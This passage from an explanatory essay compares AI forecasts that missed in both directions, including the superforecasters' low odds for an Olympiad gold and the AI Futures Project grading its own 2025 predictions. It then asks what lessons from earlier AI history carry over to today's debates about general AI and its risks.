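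Even the researchers who were right about neural networks disagree about AI today, so their record doesn't settle whether current doubts are justified. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun all kept working on neural networks while they were out of favour, and shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for that work. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Bengio has also warned that it could threaten humanity. LeCun has called such fears nonsense and thinks that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence.

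Researchers whose field was once dismissed can later dismiss a rival one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, complained in 2022 that their advocates now dismissed symbolic AI, as its leaders had once dismissed neural networks. He cited Hinton, who had told European leaders that putting more money into symbolic methods would be a huge mistake. If funders listened, they avoided another project like Cyc if Hinton was right, but if he was wrong, the hot stove effect would make the error hard to discover, because they would fund little work that could reveal it.

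### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Recent forecasts are a better guide than the reputations of the 1950s, because they have been checked against what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies forecasting, ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on other questions. It asked them when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and the specialists 8.6 per cent, the institute reported that September. Both groups had also underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

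The superforecasters had built their record on subjects that usually change slowly, where expecting little change works well. Discounting AI claims because earlier ones failed is much the same habit, and on these questions it did worse than the specialists' milder doubts.

Overly optimistic predictions are just as easy to find. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, neural networks would read scans better than radiologists could. Hospitals still employ radiologists and need more of them. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Like Herbert Simon in 1960, he had generalized from one task to a whole occupation.

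The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in April 2025 in which AI overtakes human abilities by the end of 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded its numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the forecast pace. For example, it had expected the best system to solve 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by the middle of 2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. Most of its non-numerical predictions were on schedule.

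The two records are hard to compare, since one group was looking three years ahead and the other only a few months. They do show that both general skepticism and trust in fast forecasts can mislead people today. Discounting forecasts across the board would have meant missing the Olympiad result almost entirely, and accepting the best-known fast scenario would have meant expecting everything too early. The AI Futures Project could grade its forecasts because it had given numbers, as ARPA's study group had in 1971. Dostert's "important areas" of language and Pierce's "general phonetic typewriter" were too vague for anyone to work out how wrong the speaker was.

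### What carries over to general AI

Haigh's 2023 lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, compare last century's AI with today's. Both attracted enormous publicity, needed the fastest computers and had a loose link to human thought. They differ mostly in funding and use. The earlier work was academic, government-funded and rarely applied outside the laboratory, while today's is commercial, funded by investors and used by large numbers of people.

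An overcorrection could happen differently today. ALPAC was able to end most American research on translation because the three agencies that paid for it had asked for the committee's advice. No committee has that power over private companies with paying customers. But these companies also depend on a few sponsors and very expensive machines, so a loss of confidence among investors could still cut spending faster than the evidence justified. The field would probably have data, unlike in the 1970s, because the systems already in use would keep producing results every day.

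Today's goals are also harder to check. People can mark a translation or transcript against a known input, and even there the claims of human parity in 2016 and 2018 failed once better judges looked at whole conversations and articles. Researchers do not agree on what would count as general AI, so it is easier for promoters to announce it and for sceptics to change the standard. There is no equivalent of the word error rate to settle the dispute.

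The three cases are least relevant to the debate about AI's risks. The critics doubted that a machine would ever do a particular job, and later events settled the question. None of the critics made a claim about what would happen if the machines worked too well, so their mistakes are not evidence for or against the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

Experience also misleads differently when the danger is a rare disaster. Suppose an option pays +1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 2,000 in the other one. On average it loses about 1 each time, but nine out of ten people who try it a hundred times will never see the loss and will conclude that it is worth +1. A person who wrongly gave up on the earlier option, which paid +10 or −8, could correct the mistake by trying again, whereas repeatedly trying this one eventually leads to the loss.
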